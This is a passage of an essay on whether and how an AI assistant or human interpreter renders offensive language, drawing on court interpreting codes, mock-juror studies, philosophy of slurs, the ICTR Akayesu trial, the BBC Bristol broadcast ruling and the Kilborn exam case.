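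In practice, an assistant often can't tell whom it is working for. An interpreter sees who is in the room, while an assistant may see only a pasted note and the word "translate". The language of the request is usually a clue. The tenant would write in her own language and ask for a translation into it, while the note's writer would use his own language and ask for a translation into hers. A police officer or a helpful neighbour may not fit this pattern, but they can say who they are, and a false explanation would at least shift some of the blame to the person who gave it.

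When the assistant can't tell whether the user is the tenant or the person who wrote the threat, its two possible mistakes have different consequences. If it translates the threat for the writer, it helps someone who may have other ways of getting a translation. If it mistakenly refuses the tenant, she has a threat she can't read and a Sunday deadline.

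## The interpreter's duty to render everything

Interpreters in American courts rarely have to decide whether to repeat an insult, because a code of conduct requires them to. The *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*, which judges, lawyers, court administrators and certified interpreters helped to prepare in the 1990s, is a set of rules that state courts can adopt. Its first canon requires a complete and accurate interpretation, "without altering, omitting, or adding anything to what is stated or written". The commentary applies this to every statement, even if it is obscene, rambling or incoherent, and requires interpreters to preserve the style and register of speech as well as its meaning. They must also keep the mistake when a witness seems to have misspoken.

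### A strict rule, but not a literal one

Under the Model Code, a word-for-word version is wrong when it distorts the meaning. The Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013) explains how this applies to swearing. Interpreters must not edit out foul language, but a literal translation of an obscenity can be meaningless or funny in English. They should instead keep the register and force by choosing the expression that English speakers would use in the same way and that would get the same response from listeners.

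Most of the manual's examples concern much smaller changes, which a helpful person might make without noticing.

| What the speaker says | Tempting change | What the change would do |
|---|---|---|
| "Uh-huh" | "Yes" | Make the witness sound more suited to a courtroom |
| "I, I, I didn't see it" | "I didn't see it" | Remove the hesitation |
| "Tell the jury" | "Can you please tell the jury?" | Make the lawyer more polite |
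| "What did you observe the subject to do subsequently?" | "What did you see him do next?" | Lower the register to help the witness |
| A distance in metres | The same distance in feet | Replace the witness's own figure |

Interpreters can't translate some words without making a choice that belongs to someone else. The Spanish *pinzas*, for example, can mean tweezers, pliers or clothespins. An interpreter who can't tell which the witness means should spell the word for the record and ask the judge how to clear it up, rather than guess or offer two translations. If the jury heard two, they might think the witness had hesitated between them.

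The codes are less strict about emotion. The Nevada courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* lets interpreters convey a speaker's feelings in a slightly diminished form. If a witness weeps, the interpreter should not weep too, because this might look like mockery and the judge and jury can see the tears for themselves. The California manual adds that mimicking a distressed witness can increase the effect of the testimony.

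Interpreters must also correct their own errors. In California they introduce the new version with the words "interpreter correction", so that readers of the record don't think the witness changed the story. This correction is a "marked change", in the sense used earlier. Interpreters may not correct a speaker's errors, even when the mistake is likely to look like the interpreter's.

According to the committee notes to *Florida Court Interpreter Rule 14.380*, an interpreter who is asked to leave something out must explain that the omission would violate the code and refuse, even if the request comes from an officer of the court. The notes leave that discretion to the judge, who may direct, on the record, that something go uninterpreted.

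Under the Model Code, an interpreter who learns of something that suggests imminent harm to someone should immediately tell a judicial authority who is not involved in the case. The interpreter still renders the words in full and gives the warning separately.

### Three separate reasons

The Model Code's main reason for the duty to render everything is that people who don't speak the language of the court should be in the same position as people who do. That includes having the same disadvantages. An English-speaking witness with little schooling gets no help with a lawyer's convoluted question, so an interpreter may not simplify it for a Spanish speaker. The Nevada commentary gives the example of a defendant who loses his temper and shouts obscenities at a witness. The interpreter has to render them all for the court, even though they will hurt the defence, because nobody would have cleaned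 them up for a defendant who spoke English.

The second reason is that judges and jurors assess witnesses partly by how they speak, and when a witness speaks another language they have to rely on the interpreter's version. That version "becomes the evidence" that they hear, according to the paper *Interpreting accent in the courtroom*. Swearing might make a witness seem frank to one juror and hostile to another, so an interpreter who removes it makes part of the jury's decision for them. This argument would require a full rendering even if the witness asked for a milder one.

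The third reason is that an American trial leaves an official record in English, so an appeal judge will normally read the interpreter's words, not the witness's. If those words are wrong, the error can be very hard to find later. *Interpreting in Interrogations and in Court* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2019) describes the case of five Japanese nationals arrested for importing heroin into Australia, who all had the same interpreter in their police interviews. Transcripts showed that the interpreter had summarised answers, left things out and asked her own questions, but the prosecution called the problems merely grammatical.

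These arguments usually support the same conduct in a trial, but elsewhere they may not all apply. When an interpreter helps a defendant talk privately to his lawyer, there is no jury to mislead or public record to distort. Only the argument from equal footing still applies, and it is enough to require a full rendering because the lawyer needs to know what the client said.

### What small changes do to a jury

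If jurors judge witnesses by their manner, an interpreter who changes that manner should change the jurors' judgment. The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson tested this by playing mock jurors recordings of Spanish testimony with an English interpretation. Her book *The Bilingual Courtroom* describes separate experiments on politeness, excessive formality, hedging, the passive voice and interruptions by the interpreter. In the politeness experiment, also reported in *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (Berk-Seligson, 2002), the interpreter's treatment of polite language influenced the mock jurors' impression of the witness.

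The Open University's *Remaining impartial* summarises findings from a 1996 article by Gibbons and Grabau that an interpreter's wording can change how mock jurors judge a witness, even when it alters no fact in the testimony. The jurors thought better of a witness when the interpretation contained polite terms such as "sir", which interpreters often add to a plain "no". They also preferred witnesses whose testimony the interpreter had made more formal. They generally found witnesses less intelligent or trustworthy when the interpretation used the passive voice, and words such as "well" made a witness seem unsure.

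Such differences can also affect a verdict. In the experiment reported in *Well…ah…*, a prosecution witness testified either in English or in Spanish with an English interpretation, with or without hedges and hesitations. Among mock jurors who heard the interpreted versions, 47% convicted when the witness spoke fluently and 34% when he hedged and hesitated. By tidying up hesitations like "I, I, I didn't see it", an interpreter for a prosecution witness could plausibly make a conviction more likely. The size of the effect is less certain because it also depended on the jurors' dominant language.

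The mere presence of an interpreter seems to matter less. Verdicts in that experiment did not depend on the language of the testimony. *Defending Yourself Through Someone Else* used video of a defendant accused of sexual assault or robbery. Interpreted testimony did not change mock jurors' perceptions in the way the researchers had predicted, but the interpreter's gender influenced how jurors' attitudes affected their perceptions. Accents can also matter. In *Interpreting accent in the courtroom*, listeners rated the accented versions as more credible and trustworthy than the others. A code for interpreters cannot remove influences like these, which is a reason for it to control the influences it can.

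The experiments on jurors mostly concern courtesy and hesitation, so they don't establish whether swearing helps or harms a witness. The argument for rendering it in full doesn't depend on the answer, because the interpreter can't predict how a particular jury will react and so can't be confident that a milder version is harmless.

Changes to the questions can be just as serious. The California manual cites a study in which people who were asked how fast cars were going when they "smashed" gave higher estimates than people who heard a milder verb. Some also remembered broken glass that wasn't there. An interpreter who strengthens or softens a lawyer's verb could therefore change the witness's answer.

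### What interpreters do with swearing and slurs

Interpreters often depart from the rule without meaning to. Berk-Seligson spent seven months observing Spanish–English interpreting in federal, state and municipal courts and recorded 114 hours of proceedings. She found that interpreters could make testimony or questions harsher than the original, or softer and more cooperative, mostly unconsciously. Professional interpreters overwhelmingly told her that vocabulary was their main linguistic problem. They gave little thought to pragmatics, which includes how a sentence conveys politeness, blame or aggression. In the terms used earlier, they paid attention to wording and meaning but let register and force change.

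Goodman-Delahunty presents results from a simulated police interview in which 98 interpreters working with Spanish, Mandarin or Arabic rendered a suspect's profanity, either in the same room or over a video or audio link. The lines included "Don't I have the bloody right to visit other countries?" and a stronger one about deleting a Facebook account. In both, the swear word shows the officer that the suspect is irritated, though it adds no information about what the suspect did. Experienced, qualified interpreters came closest to reproducing the effect of the original.

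Training also seems to affect what interpreters believe their job is. In a separate experiment with 100 Spanish–English participants in Sydney, 89% of the trained interpreters saw their role as neutral and thought they had a duty to report everything, compared with 57% of the untrained bilinguals. Each participant interpreted a scripted interview of 60 questions and answers about a drug importation, with professional actors as the officer and the suspect. The script included small signals officers use to build rapport, such as "don't worry" or the suspect's first name. Trained interpreters kept 85% of the verbal signals, and untrained bilinguals kept 60%. Goodman-Delahunty reports that differences in how participants understood the role accounted for 37% of the differences in their proficiency.

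This is good evidence that professional interpreters do better than bilinguals who happen to be available. It's weaker evidence that learning the rule explains the difference, because the trained group probably also had better technique and more practice. Both explanations matter for an assistant, because it could have a clear instruction to render everything and still misjudge how rude a phrase is.

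That judgement is difficult even for people who want to be faithful. Hijazo-Gascón, Gómez-Bedoya and Filipovic (2024), in *Interpreting swearwords in police interviews and perceived offensiveness of insults*, asked 36 interpreting students to translate 30 insults in three contexts, and had 204 British and 178 Spanish native speakers rate how offensive the insults were. The ratings varied between the two groups, so a dictionary equivalent may be stronger or weaker than the original. In a police interview, this can affect how serious the officer thinks the offence was. An interpreter who always chooses the most familiar equivalent can therefore make insults milder or harsher without leaving anything out.

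Interpreters of politicians' speeches work under less specific rules. Magdalena Bartłomiejczyk's *How much noise can you make through an interpreter?* (2020) examines racist statements that Janusz Korwin-Mikke, a Polish member of the European Parliament, made in plenary speeches between 2014 and 2018. It compares his Polish statements with their English and German interpretations, and his English statements with their Polish and German ones. The interpreters sometimes preserved the effect, sometimes softened it slightly or radically, and occasionally strengthened it. Slight softening seemed to be the most common result. They tended to tone down racial slurs and to omit racism that was only implied.

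Omitting implied racism is probably a harder failure to notice than toning down a slur. A listener who compares the recordings can hear that a word has changed, but an insinuation may depend on half a sentence that sounds unnecessary, especially to someone interpreting while the speaker continues.

In 2014, Korwin-Mikke used the most offensive English slur for Black people, and the Polish interpreter said *Murzyni*. Bartłomiejczyk considers that word slightly less racially charged, and says in Science in Poland's *Lost in translation?* that she doesn't know what she would have done herself. Her earlier research on British Eurosceptics, chiefly Nigel Farage, found that interpreters into Polish softened more than 70% of rude statements, including more than 10% that they neutralised completely.

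She later found a similar pattern in how interpreters handled Korwin-Mikke's sexist remarks. He called Angela Merkel "a blonde woman from Berlin", and the German interpreter called her simply a woman, or even a lady (*eine Dame*). In Bartłomiejczyk's *Interpreting sexist discourse in the European parliament*, the softening was particularly strong when the sexism lay only in the choice of words. This makes sense if interpreters under pressure prioritise content over wording.

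Bartłomiejczyk doesn't present these results as a criticism. She says that existing codes for conference interpreters don't specify how to handle controversial content, and that some of the softening may be a side effect of fast speech or of differences between the languages. Whether or not the softening is deliberate, a member who hears only *eine Dame* has no reason to object, and the speaker avoids the reaction his own words would have provoked.

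### When the witness is the one who softens

Court interpreters can also distort testimony by making it more explicit. This became an important problem at the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, which the United Nations set up to try people responsible for the 1994 genocide. Witnesses often described rape indirectly, so an explicit translation could be harsher than what they had said.

*Sociolinguistic Challenges of Prosecuting Rape as Genocide* analyses the trial of Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of a Rwandan municipality, whom the tribunal convicted of genocide in 1998. The judgment was the first to recognise rape as a means of committing genocide. Rape was a taboo subject in Rwanda, and the country's language, Kinyarwanda, had no word for it. Witnesses used four expressions, which literally meant to commit adultery, to have intercourse with a woman or marry her, to share a bed, and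 to take by force. The first three don't indicate whether the woman consented. Opinio Juris' *Translation Issues at the ICTR* (2006) reports that Akayesu complained because the interpreters had rendered different expressions simply as "rape".

In one hearing, Akayesu objected to the interpreting while a witness known as JJ was describing how militiamen had taken girls and women into a forest. He told the judges that she had said the men did what they wanted with them, that the interpreter had introduced the word "rape", and that there was a difference between the two.

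The study defends the interpreter. Rwandan women commonly used "they did what they wanted" to describe rape, so the French word *violer* conveyed what JJ meant, and Akayesu had an obvious interest in the vaguer literal reading. This is persuasive about meaning, but the rendering also hid the witness's reticence, and the interpreter settled a disputed point without telling the judges. A better version would have kept "they did what they wanted with them" and explained separately that Rwandans often use the phrase for rape. The American Model Code provides for this when a phrase has no direct equivalent, as long as the interpreter asks the court's permission to explain.

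Interpreters at the same trial also erred by being too mild. Another witness, OO, recalled what militiamen had told Akayesu they were going to do to a group of girls. The interpreter hesitated over the verb *kurongora*, checked it with the witness and chose a French phrase for having sex. A second interpreter, working from the French, quoted the men in English as saying they would "sleep with" and "make love to" the girls. The English is gentle enough to suggest consent, which nothing in the scene supports.

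Alphonse Mpatswenumugabo, who interpreted at the tribunal, recalled that women who had been raped were sometimes unwilling to say so, and that innuendo was difficult to interpret. Sometimes the interpreters felt that a witness was lying, but he regarded that as none of their business. To convey an innuendo, an interpreter has to work out what the witness means, but neutrality requires her to keep to herself whether she believes it.

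In *Myriad meanings*, Drenk, Shenouda and colleagues (2026) searched for euphemisms in the English transcripts of 64 testimonies from 16 of the tribunal's cases, 13,755 pages in all. They had expected many and found 61. They attribute 48 to one expert witness, Alison Des Forges, who was often explaining how Rwandans talked. Only five came from witnesses who had been directly involved in or affected by the crimes.

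These witnesses may have spoken plainly in court, perhaps because lawyers had prepared them to, or the interpreters may have replaced their euphemisms with plain English. The transcripts print the English words under the witness's name and don't mark what the interpreter changed. Without a record of those changes, researchers still can't separate the testimony from its rendering two decades later, and the low count reveals little about how the witnesses spoke. Drenk and colleagues recommend that interpreters flag ambiguous terms, give a literal translation with a cultural explanation, and check the intended meaning with the witness.

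### Speaking up without changing the words

Medical interpreters work under a similar rule, but with fewer people around to protect the patient. In its National Standards of Practice, the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care expects interpreters to repeat everything, even if it seems redundant, irrelevant or rude. A patient who insults the doctor is entitled to have the insult translated. But the standards allow interpreters to speak out to protect someone from serious harm, for example if the doctor has overlooked a patient's life-threatening allergy.

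A court interpreter would usually have to leave a similar oversight to the lawyers. This difference is reasonable, since a consulting room has no opposing counsel whose job is to spot mistakes. But medical interpreters are no freer to edit what people say. When they intervene, they speak in their own voice, and the doctor can tell the interpreter's remark from the patient's.

### Which reasons carry over to an assistant?

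Of the reasons for the interpreter's duty, equal footing applies best to AI assistants. Anyone who knew the language of the tenant's note would have understood the threat immediately, and a full translation puts the tenant in the same position. The argument also applies outside court and to barriers other than language. A blind person who asks an assistant to read out a photographed letter depends on it in the same way, as does a deaf person who asks for a transcript of a voicemail.

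It also protects the freedom to be rude, which native speakers already have. Suppose the tenant wants a foul-mouthed complaint about her broken heating translated into her landlord's language. An assistant that quietly makes it courteous takes that choice away from her, and the landlord may conclude that she isn't very angry. The argument doesn't cover the man who threatened her, because native speakers have no right to make threats either.

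The argument is weaker when the user faces no barrier to reading the text. Someone who asks for a summary of a long hateful post in their own language could read it themselves, and mainly wants to save time. A misleading summary would still be bad, but it wouldn't put them at a disadvantage to other people.

The argument about jurors applies when the user has to judge the person who wrote or said the words. The tenant has to decide whether the writer is serious and whether to ring the police, and an unusual phrase might help her work out which neighbour he is. In one respect she needs more fidelity than a jury does, because she has only the text. Jurors can also see the witness's face, so an interpreter can convey the emotion in a slightly weaker form. By contrast, a shopper who translates an obscene review of a kettle wants to know whether the kettle leaks, and would lose very little if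 the assistant replaced the swear words with asterisks.

The need for a reliable record often matters less outside court, because a user who pastes in a written text still has the original. The tenant can take her note to a second translator. But spoken words are gone unless someone recorded them, whether a witness says them in court or a phone interprets them at the tenant's door. A reliable record also matters more when someone passes on a rendering without its source. If a police officer copies only the translation into a case file, later readers are in the same position as the researchers with the Rwandan transcripts.

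The greatest difference between a court and an assistant is the safeguards. A court has a judge, opposing lawyers and sometimes a second interpreter, and everyone knows who the parties are. Akayesu could challenge the word "rape" because he spoke both Kinyarwanda and French. An assistant has one user, whom it can't identify and who often asked for the rendering because they can't check it themselves. An unmarked change by an assistant is more dangerous than one by a court interpreter because there may be nobody to catch it.

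The missing safeguards also weaken the case for copying the court's rule in full. An interpreter can safely repeat a threat in court because the judge controls the room and everyone present understands that the words are evidence. The court has also already decided that the witness should speak and that these people should listen, whereas nobody has made that decision when a stranger pastes a threatening note into an assistant and asks for a translation. The codes therefore offer good guidance on how to render a text but little on whether the assistant should take on the task, and even human interpreters can ask to be excused from a case.

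Florida's rule about requests to omit something needs adapting for a similar reason. A court interpreter serves the court, so no lawyer or witness can excuse her from translating everything. But only the tenant will rely on the tenant's translation, so if she asks the assistant to leave out the slur, she deceives nobody and should get what she asked for. It would be different if her landlord wanted to show a housing inspector a translation of her complaint and asked the assistant to leave out the paragraph about the mould, because the inspector would be relying on a translation that someone else had cut. Only a person who will rely on a translation can waive completeness, and if other people will rely on it too, the omission should be visible to them.

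Other parts of the codes need almost no adapting. An assistant that notices a mistranslation three messages later can label its correction, as a California interpreter would, so that the tenant doesn't think the note itself has changed. An assistant that interprets aloud doesn't need to imitate a shouting man to convey that he is shouting. If a text contains a threat, the assistant can translate it in full and then add, clearly in its own voice, that the reader may want to contact the police.

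## Quoting an offensive word and using it

A court interpreter can repeat a slur without apology because everyone in the room knows she is quoting. Philosophers call this *mentioning* a word (talking about the word itself or reporting that someone said it), as distinct from *using* it (applying it to something).

- My sister married an attorney. (use)
- "Attorney" has eight letters. (mention)
- The sign on the door reads "Attorney". (mention)

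Replacing "attorney" with "lawyer" doesn't change whom the sister married, but it makes both mentions false. The difference between using a word and quoting it is less clear in reports without quotation marks. "Her client said that she was a crook" conveys what the client thought, but the client may have said "thief", and the person reporting it may or may not agree.

A translation mentions its source's words, even without quotation marks, because the person who asked for it wants to know what the text says. When a tenant reads an English slur in a translation of a note she received, the assistant is reporting the writer's insult. If the writer pushes the same translation under her door, he is using the slur to insult her. The text alone therefore doesn't show whether a slur is used or mentioned.

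### Does quotation make a slur harmless?

Some people conclude that there is nothing wrong with quoting a slur. Their argument has two premises:

1. A slur wrongs people when someone uses it to express contempt for them.
2. Someone who quotes a slur mentions it and does not use it.
3. So quoting a slur wrongs nobody.

The conclusion follows only if the only way to wrong someone with a slur is to use it contemptuously, and most objections are to that assumption. The second premise is also open to doubt. If a man smiles at his neighbour, asks if she knows what his father called people like her, and tells her, he has insulted her even though he quoted his father accurately.

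Most philosophers think a slur offends because of something it means or conveys. Anderson and Lepore (2013) argue in *What Did You Call Me?* and its companion paper, *Slurring Words*, that slurs offend because they are prohibited words. On this view, quoting a slur also breaks the prohibition, because the speaker still says the word.

The theory explains why some effects of slurs survive even in quotation. Quoting a sentence normally doesn't commit a speaker to what it implies, so a reporter who quotes "Tom has stopped drinking" doesn't suggest that Tom ever drank. Slurs are an exception, and Beaver and Stanley call them "hyper-projective" for this reason in a text drawn from their book *The Politics of Language*. But the theory doesn't explain why people prohibited these words in particular. They probably did so because others had long used the words to humiliate people, so a full explanation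 still has to include meaning and history. And if the offence comes from a rule, a community can make exceptions to it, as courts do when the words are quoted as evidence.

In later work with Una Stojnić, Lepore traces the offence to a slur's *articulation*, its spoken or written form. In *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (2025), they hold that producing a slur remains "inherently risky" even when the speaker has a political, educational or artistic aim. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, replies that the articulation offends only because people recognise a particular word in it. If the sound or spelling causes the offence, substitutes such as initials should remove most of it. If the offence comes from recognising the word, initials may remove less, because they work only when the reader can tell what they stand for.

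A simpler objection, which doesn't depend on a theory of meaning, is that hearing a slur quoted can hurt. Someone whose attackers shouted the word may feel the same fear when a lecturer reads it aloud, whatever the lecturer's purpose. Defenders of quotation can reply that causing pain isn't always wrong, since a doctor's diagnosis may hurt far more and patients still want to hear it. But the doctor is justified because the patient needs the information, so a person who quotes a slur should be able to say what the listener gains from the exact word. The distinction between use and mention shows that the person quoting isn't expressing contempt, but it doesn't show what the listener gains.

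### How offensive people find a reported slur

People should find a reported slur inoffensive if quotation made slurs harmless, and as bad as the original if the whole offence were breaking a prohibition on the word. Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi (2019), in *How bad is it to report a slur?*, compared slurs with ordinary insults in three settings: alone, in a direct statement ("X is a P"), and in an indirect report ("Y said that X is a P").

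Slurs seemed more offensive than insults when the words appeared alone. When the words were used in a sentence about someone, slurs seemed less offensive than they had alone, and insults seemed more offensive. The researchers attribute this to the different information the two kinds of word carry. An insult like "idiot" plausibly needs a target before it insults anyone, while a slur already picks out a group. Reporting the sentence indirectly made both kinds less offensive, but still offensive.

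A follow-up study in Italian, *Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2023), compared more ways of reporting. The examples below apply its four forms to the tenant's note.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Original statement | You are a [slur]. |
| Direct speech | The note said: "You are a [slur]." |
| Mixed quotation | The note said that you are "a [slur]". |
| Indirect speech | The note said that you are a [slur]. |

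Every kind of report again reduced the offence without removing it. That supports the 2019 result, although three of the four researchers had also run the earlier experiment. In the follow-up, people also judged slurs, but not insults, more offensive in indirect speech than in direct speech. The researchers hypothesise that speakers use quotation marks to distance themselves from a slur.

Cepollaro and colleagues count the 2019 result against the view that slurs are simply prohibited words. A defender of that view could answer that someone who uses a slur both breaks the prohibition and insults a person, which would explain why the original use seems worse than a report of it. The result counts at least as strongly against the view that quotation makes a slur harmless.

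These judgements concern isolated sentences, so they can't settle whether a speaker with a good reason should say the word. But they do favour putting the slur in quotation marks if an assistant includes it in a summary of the note. If the assistant writes "The author says you are a [slur]" without quotation marks around the slur, it seems to be using the word itself.

### The case for quoting the exact word

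In *The New Taboo* (2020), the American law professors Randall Kennedy and Eugene Volokh argue that professors should be free to quote the N-word accurately. They are responding to a series of disputes in which professors had read the word aloud from court cases, historical documents or works by Martin Luther King and James Baldwin. Kennedy, who is Black and grew up in a family that had fled segregation, writes that people have called him the word. Both also respect colleagues who choose never to say it.

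Their main evidence is what judges do. A search of the legal database Westlaw found over 9,500 opinions since 2000 that spelled the word out, and about a third as many that had "N-word" or a version with missing letters. More than 10,000 appellate briefs contained the full word, including some from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, while fewer than 3,000 contained an expurgated version. Newspapers differ sharply from courts. One common obscenity appeared in over 10,000 opinions but only sixteen times in the print editions of 48 major papers.

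There is less evidence about speech, because the available transcripts cover perhaps 2% of the relevant cases. In those transcripts, lawyers and judges said the full word about twice as often as the euphemism.

Kennedy and Volokh infer that judges value an accurate account of the facts and see a sharp difference between using a slur and mentioning it. In a 2020 opinion, a federal judge doubted that people who use the N-word today could be free of racial bias. She quoted the word several times in the same opinion, so she presumably didn't consider quoting it the same as using it.

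Sometimes a case does depend on the exact word. A defendant who claims self-defence may need to repeat what the other man shouted, to show why he expected an attack. Jurors may have to decide whether a variant spelling of the N-word is less offensive than the usual one. In a 2008 labour dispute, the judge had asked witnesses not to keep repeating the slur. When a witness then reported that someone had said "the N-word", the judge couldn't tell whether that person had used the euphemism or the witness was following instructions. Kennedy and Volokh think such confusion is rare, but in this case the polite substitute damaged the evidence.

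Judicial practice is weaker support for full quotation in general. The same search turned up roughly 3,000 opinions with expurgated versions, and nothing suggests those judges had trouble deciding their cases. Kennedy and Volokh say judges quote in full even when an expurgated version would convey much the same information. They also cite a Colorado court that reproduced a slur "reluctantly" to give an uncensored account. In a Rhode Island decision excerpted on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges quoted a defendant's slurs because what he had allegedly said was central to his appeal. This is a better reason than a general preference for uncensored accounts, but it applies to fewer cases.

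The replies mostly concern the word's effect on listeners. A group of law review editors objected that saying the word in class burdens Black students in a way it doesn't burden others. Michael McConnell, a Stanford professor, had quoted a remark containing the word that is attributed to the American revolutionary Patrick Henry. He defended his decision not to "sugar coat" racism, but promised not to say the word again because it had hurt his students. The legal news site Above the Law welcomed his response and reported that another law professor, Richard Thompson Ford, considered the distinction between use and mention ultimately irrelevant to the dispute.

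Kennedy and Volokh answer that "lynching", "rape" and "Auschwitz" are also painful words, and that universities discuss them without euphemism. But a euphemism for lynching would hide what happened, while a historian who writes that the mob shouted "the N-word" has told readers exactly which word it shouted. Readers lose very little information when a slur is replaced with a substitute that clear.

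They have a stronger reply for law students. Lawyers will hear slurs from witnesses and clients and may need to repeat them, so a law school should prepare students for this, as a medical school prepares students for the sight of blood. They also argue that distress depends partly on how institutions respond to it, so teaching students that a quotation is no reason to feel hurt could reduce the hurt. This is plausible for people who have chosen a profession and will have years to get used to it, but it doesn't apply to television viewers or to a tenant who finds a threat under her door.

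A white student who often heard the word in songs and films wrote to a professor that what had shaken her was hearing it from the person who held power in the classroom. Kennedy and Volokh take her letter as a sign that students need better training. It also suggests that listeners react to who is speaking as well as to the word. Kennedy and Volokh accept that a speaker's identity can help people interpret an ambiguous remark, but reject any rule that would let Black professors quote the word and forbid white ones to. The British broadcasting regulator gave the speaker's race more weight than they do.

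### The BBC's report from Bristol

In July 2020, a driver in Bristol drove onto the pavement and hit a young Black hospital worker who was walking to his bus stop. Witnesses said that two men jumped out of the car and racially abused him before running off, and police treated the attack as a possible hate crime. According to Ofcom's decision *Points West* (2021), the BBC's regional news programme covered the story in the early afternoon of 28 July and ran a fuller report at 18:30 that included the N-word once, in full. The BBC repeated this report later that evening and on its national news channel the next morning.

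The studio presenter warned viewers about offensive language, and the reporter, who was white, warned them again just before the word. She then said that the men had hurled racial abuse, "calling him a", and completed the sentence with the slur. People in the Italian study judged slurs more offensive in indirect speech like this than in direct quotation. British viewers might have objected just as strongly to a direct quotation, partly because they could not hear the quotation marks that a newspaper can use to show whose word it is printing.

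BBC News reported in *BBC receives 18,600 complaints over use of racial slur in news report* that the BBC had received 18,656 complaints by 2 August. Only one item had attracted more since the corporation adopted its current complaints system in 2017. The BBC defended the broadcast on 4 August. The victim's family had asked it to show his injuries and report the racist language in full, and senior editors had independently decided that the context justified the word.

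Five days later the director-general, Tony Hall, told staff that the BBC had made a mistake. He accepted that the report was important and well-intentioned journalism, but said it had distressed many people. The BBC then required staff to refer any decision about broadcasting racist terms to the head of their division.

Ofcom agreed that the story mattered to the public and that the word demonstrated the racist nature of the attack. It still found that the very high potential for offence was "not justified by the context". Its research had shown that audiences consider the N-word among the most unacceptable words on television, and that some consider it unacceptable in any context. Ofcom thought that hearing the word from a white reporter was likely to make the offence worse. The item was also recorded, so the editors had time to choose otherwise. Viewers didn't know about the family's request,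 and Ofcom doubted that telling them would have been enough. It took no further action because the BBC had apologised and changed its procedures.

The family's request deserves more weight than this reasoning gives it. They wanted the public to know what the attackers had said to their son, and a vague phrase like "racial abuse" could also describe much milder words. But reporting that the men had called him "the N-word" would have met most of that need. Saying the word in full would have made the report more forceful, and perhaps shown a refusal to spare the audience, but it would have added hardly any information about the attack.

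A month before the Bristol report, a guest on ITV's breakfast programme said the same word twice during a live debate about racism. According to Ofcom's *Good Morning Britain* (2020), the presenter had asked the guest, Shola Mos-Shogbamimu, a Black lawyer and activist, about the word in rap lyrics. She said it once to explain what "the N-word" meant and once to argue that it is racist when white people say it. ITV hadn't known that she would say it, so viewers got no warning. Forty people complained, but Ofcom cleared ITV because it found strong justification in the context.

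| | *Points West* | *Good Morning Britain* |
|---|---|---|
| Why the speaker said it | To report what attackers shouted | To discuss the word itself |
| Speaker | White reporter | Black guest |
| Preparation | Recorded and approved by editors | Live and unexpected |
| Warnings | Two before the word | None |
| Ofcom's view of the context | Did not justify the word | Justified the word |

The speaker's race and the difference between a live debate and a prepared script seem to explain much of the contrast between these cases. Warnings clearly didn't decide them, and the need for the word doesn't seem to have done so either. The ITV presenter had already said "the N-word" several times, and few viewers can have needed a definition, while the BBC's reporter was at least describing evidence of a crime. Kennedy and Volokh would object to making anything depend on race. An assistant can avoid that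 dispute to some extent, since it belongs to no racial group and can't claim any exemption that group members may have. But when it writes a script, a particular person will have to read it aloud, and that person's race may still matter.

### When initials offend too

The BBC could have avoided most of the complaints by saying "the N-word", as many of those who complained suggested. Jason Kilborn, a law professor at the University of Illinois Chicago, used a substitute, and students still objected. The Seventh Circuit's account of his case in *Kilborn v. Amiridis* (2025) comes from his own legal complaint, which the federal appeals court had to accept as true at that stage.

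For about ten years, Kilborn had set the same exam question about a fictional employee who quit her job after a meeting at which other managers called her "n_" and "b_". A bracketed note explained that these were "profane expressions for African Americans and women". In December 2020, some students who took the exam objected. A petition reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy called the wording inexcusable and said that it had shocked students. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, reported that some critics thought Kilborn had printed the words in full, and that a student who had taken the exam tried to correct those critics.

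Kilborn expressed regret to his class and spent four hours on a video call with a member of the Black Law Students Association. During the call he joked that the dean might have feared he would "become homicidal" if he read the petition. The university put him on leave and barred him from campus for several days, until he had taken a drug test and a medical examination. It then investigated the exam, his later conversations with students and some remarks from earlier classes, and concluded he had broken its harassment rules. He lost a 2% raise and had to complete an eight-week diversity course before he could teach again.

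He sued university officials, and a trial judge dismissed his claims. In March 2025 the appeals court revived his claim that officials had punished him for protected speech. It held that his exam question concerned a matter of public interest because it was meant to give future lawyers practice with a highly charged situation they might face at work. The court left for later proceedings whether his interest in asking the question outweighed the university's interest in preventing harassment, because the two sides disagreed about why officials had punished him.

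When the Seventh Circuit declined to rehear *Jason Kilborn v. Michael Amiridis* (2025), Judge Frank Easterbrook argued in a separate statement that a university may require its professors to avoid offensive language in exams or let them use it, and that judges and juries shouldn't make that choice for it. The university had not made this argument. Easterbrook left open whether Kilborn's wording was a good idea.

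The exam is a useful test of substitutes because the substitution was clearly visible. Readers could see that Kilborn had removed letters, and the bracketed note explained what kind of words they belonged to. According to the petition, students had to decide whether certain information counted as "work product", material prepared for a lawsuit that the other side usually can't demand to see. They didn't need the full slurs to answer that, and arguably didn't need the initials. The phrase "racist and sexist slurs" would have been enough, though it would have made the meeting sound less ugly and so given students less of the practice Kilborn had in mind.

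Students may have reacted this way because readers complete the word in their heads, as Antony's theory would suggest. Or the setting may have mattered more than the letters, because students can't leave an exam to calm down and a few minutes of distress might lower their marks. Timing probably mattered too, because earlier classes had answered the same question without a comparable protest, and the 2020 exam followed a summer of worldwide demonstrations against racism. Whichever explanation is right, people can still take offence at initials.

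Initials are useful because readers can work out the word from them, so that is a poor reason to stop using them. If that alone made a substitute unacceptable, "the N-word" would be unacceptable too, and only general descriptions such as "a racist slur" would remain. Those are often good enough, but not for a reader who needs to know which slur it was.

### A translation for the target and a script for the public

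These disputes suggest four questions to ask before repeating an offensive word. The answers are very different for the tenant who wants her note translated and a reporter preparing a broadcast about it.

| Question | Tenant's translation | Reporter's script |
|---|---|---|
| Does the purpose need the exact word? | Often: it shows how hostile the writer is and may help the police | Rarely: the public mainly needs to know that the threat was racist |
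| Who will meet it? | The person it was aimed at, in private | A large audience, including other members of her group |
| Did they choose to? | She asked what the note says | Most viewers only turned on the news |
| What would a visible substitute lose? | The word itself, which she can't look up in a note she can't read | Little, if viewers know the word or don't need it |

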